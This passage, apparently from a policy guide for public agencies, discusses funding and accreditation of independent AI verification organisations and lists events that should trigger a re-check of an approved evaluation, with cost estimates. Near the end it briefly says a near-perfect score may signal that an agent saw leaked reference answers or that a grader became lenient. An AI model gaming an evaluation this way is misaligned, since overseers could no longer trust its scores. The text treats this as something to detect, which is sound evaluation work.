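The opt-in fee is the weak point. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and if a few large companies supply most of the money, the clearinghouse will have a reason to please them. Accreditation also adds cost and delay. Strict standards could leave auditing to a few large firms, and a slow process could keep an auditor waiting while new models come out.

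### Independent verification organisations

Kalkar and colleagues' November 2026 paper is about independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Under most proposals, IVOs would look for catastrophic risks in the most advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues want them to cover ordinary uses as well, such as an AI tutor in a school, and to tie each finding to one version of the system and one setting.

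Under their plan, one body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and review their work. A separately governed fund would choose the IVO for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages, whatever it found. The main difference from the clearinghouse's voluntary fees is that the law would require developers to contribute to the fund. The paper cites credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

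The plan's proposals on methods are the most useful part for a public body that adopts tests. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion. They want research and measurement institutes to test evaluation methods and publish the results, and each IVO to justify its choice of method. An agency could then look up whether anyone had already compared a judge with specialists before spending $8,950 on its own comparison.

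*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, presents them as doing real evaluation rather than only checking what companies disclose. Connecticut authorised a pilot of up to five IVOs in May 2026, and California passed a framework for designating them in September, though it does not require anyone to obtain an evaluation.

Most of the supporting institutions either do not exist or have no mandate for this work, and all of them would need funding. Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, including governments. A compulsory fund would stop developers from choosing their evaluators, but it would not make the evaluators think differently from developers. According to the paper, the small pool of qualified people overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire, and many share the same social circles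 and views of risk. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organisations like it could gain from the proposed system.

Accreditation raises the same question about possible conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under a White House agreement with AI companies, and calls the gap a loophole. The question is fair, but Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance.

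An agency that has to decide this year cannot wait for either scheme. It can do the checks that need few resources itself, hire its own specialists for the marking, and ask a national institute whether anyone has already reviewed the test. Even when accredited bodies become available, the agency will still have to decide. Kalkar and colleagues regard an IVO's findings as evidence for regulators and buyers to interpret rather than as a verdict.

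### What should trigger a new check

An approval can go out of date even if nobody touches the test. The agency should therefore name the events that will reopen its decision, and say which checks it will repeat. Using the invented costs from the summarising case:

| Trigger | What to repeat | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new type of model | A small batch, and specialists' marks on 100 new summaries | $6,000 |
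| Scores near the ceiling | The power calculation, and a reading of the items that the best agents fail | $1,000 |
| Leaked items | A reading of 40 replacement items | $3,200, plus the cost of writing them |
| A changed grader | The known answers, and the judge's marks on the 200 stored summaries | $400 |
| A new use | Every check, starting with what the test measures | Up to $16,000 |

A new type of model can fail in ways the builder did not foresee. If the next summarising agents can search other government files, they might add a true fact from the wrong folder, and a judge that looks for false statements could pass the summary.

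Small faults matter more when scores are close to 100%. The agency read 40 of the 240 items and found two wrong reference answers, so the 200 unread items may contain about ten more. If a wrong reference answer causes a good summary to fail, even a faultless agent would score only about 96%. The agency could then learn very little from a difference between agents at 95% and 97%. A score of 99% would be a sign that the agent had seen the reference answers or that the judge had become too lenient.

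A change of grader is the easiest trigger to deal with, provided that the agency kept the specialists' marks and never showed them to the vendor. The agency can have the new grader mark the same 200 summaries and compare its marks with the specialists' in an afternoon.

A new use of the score is the easiest trigger to miss, because the items, software and scores stay the same. The expiry date in the decision letter gives the agency at least one chance to ask how people are using the score.

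When a trigger occurs, the agency should stop relying on new scores until it has finished the check. It may also need to reopen old decisions, depending on when the problem began. A shortlist from March can stand if the vendor changed the judge in May, but if someone leaked the items in February, the agency should recheck any agent that made that shortlist by a few points.
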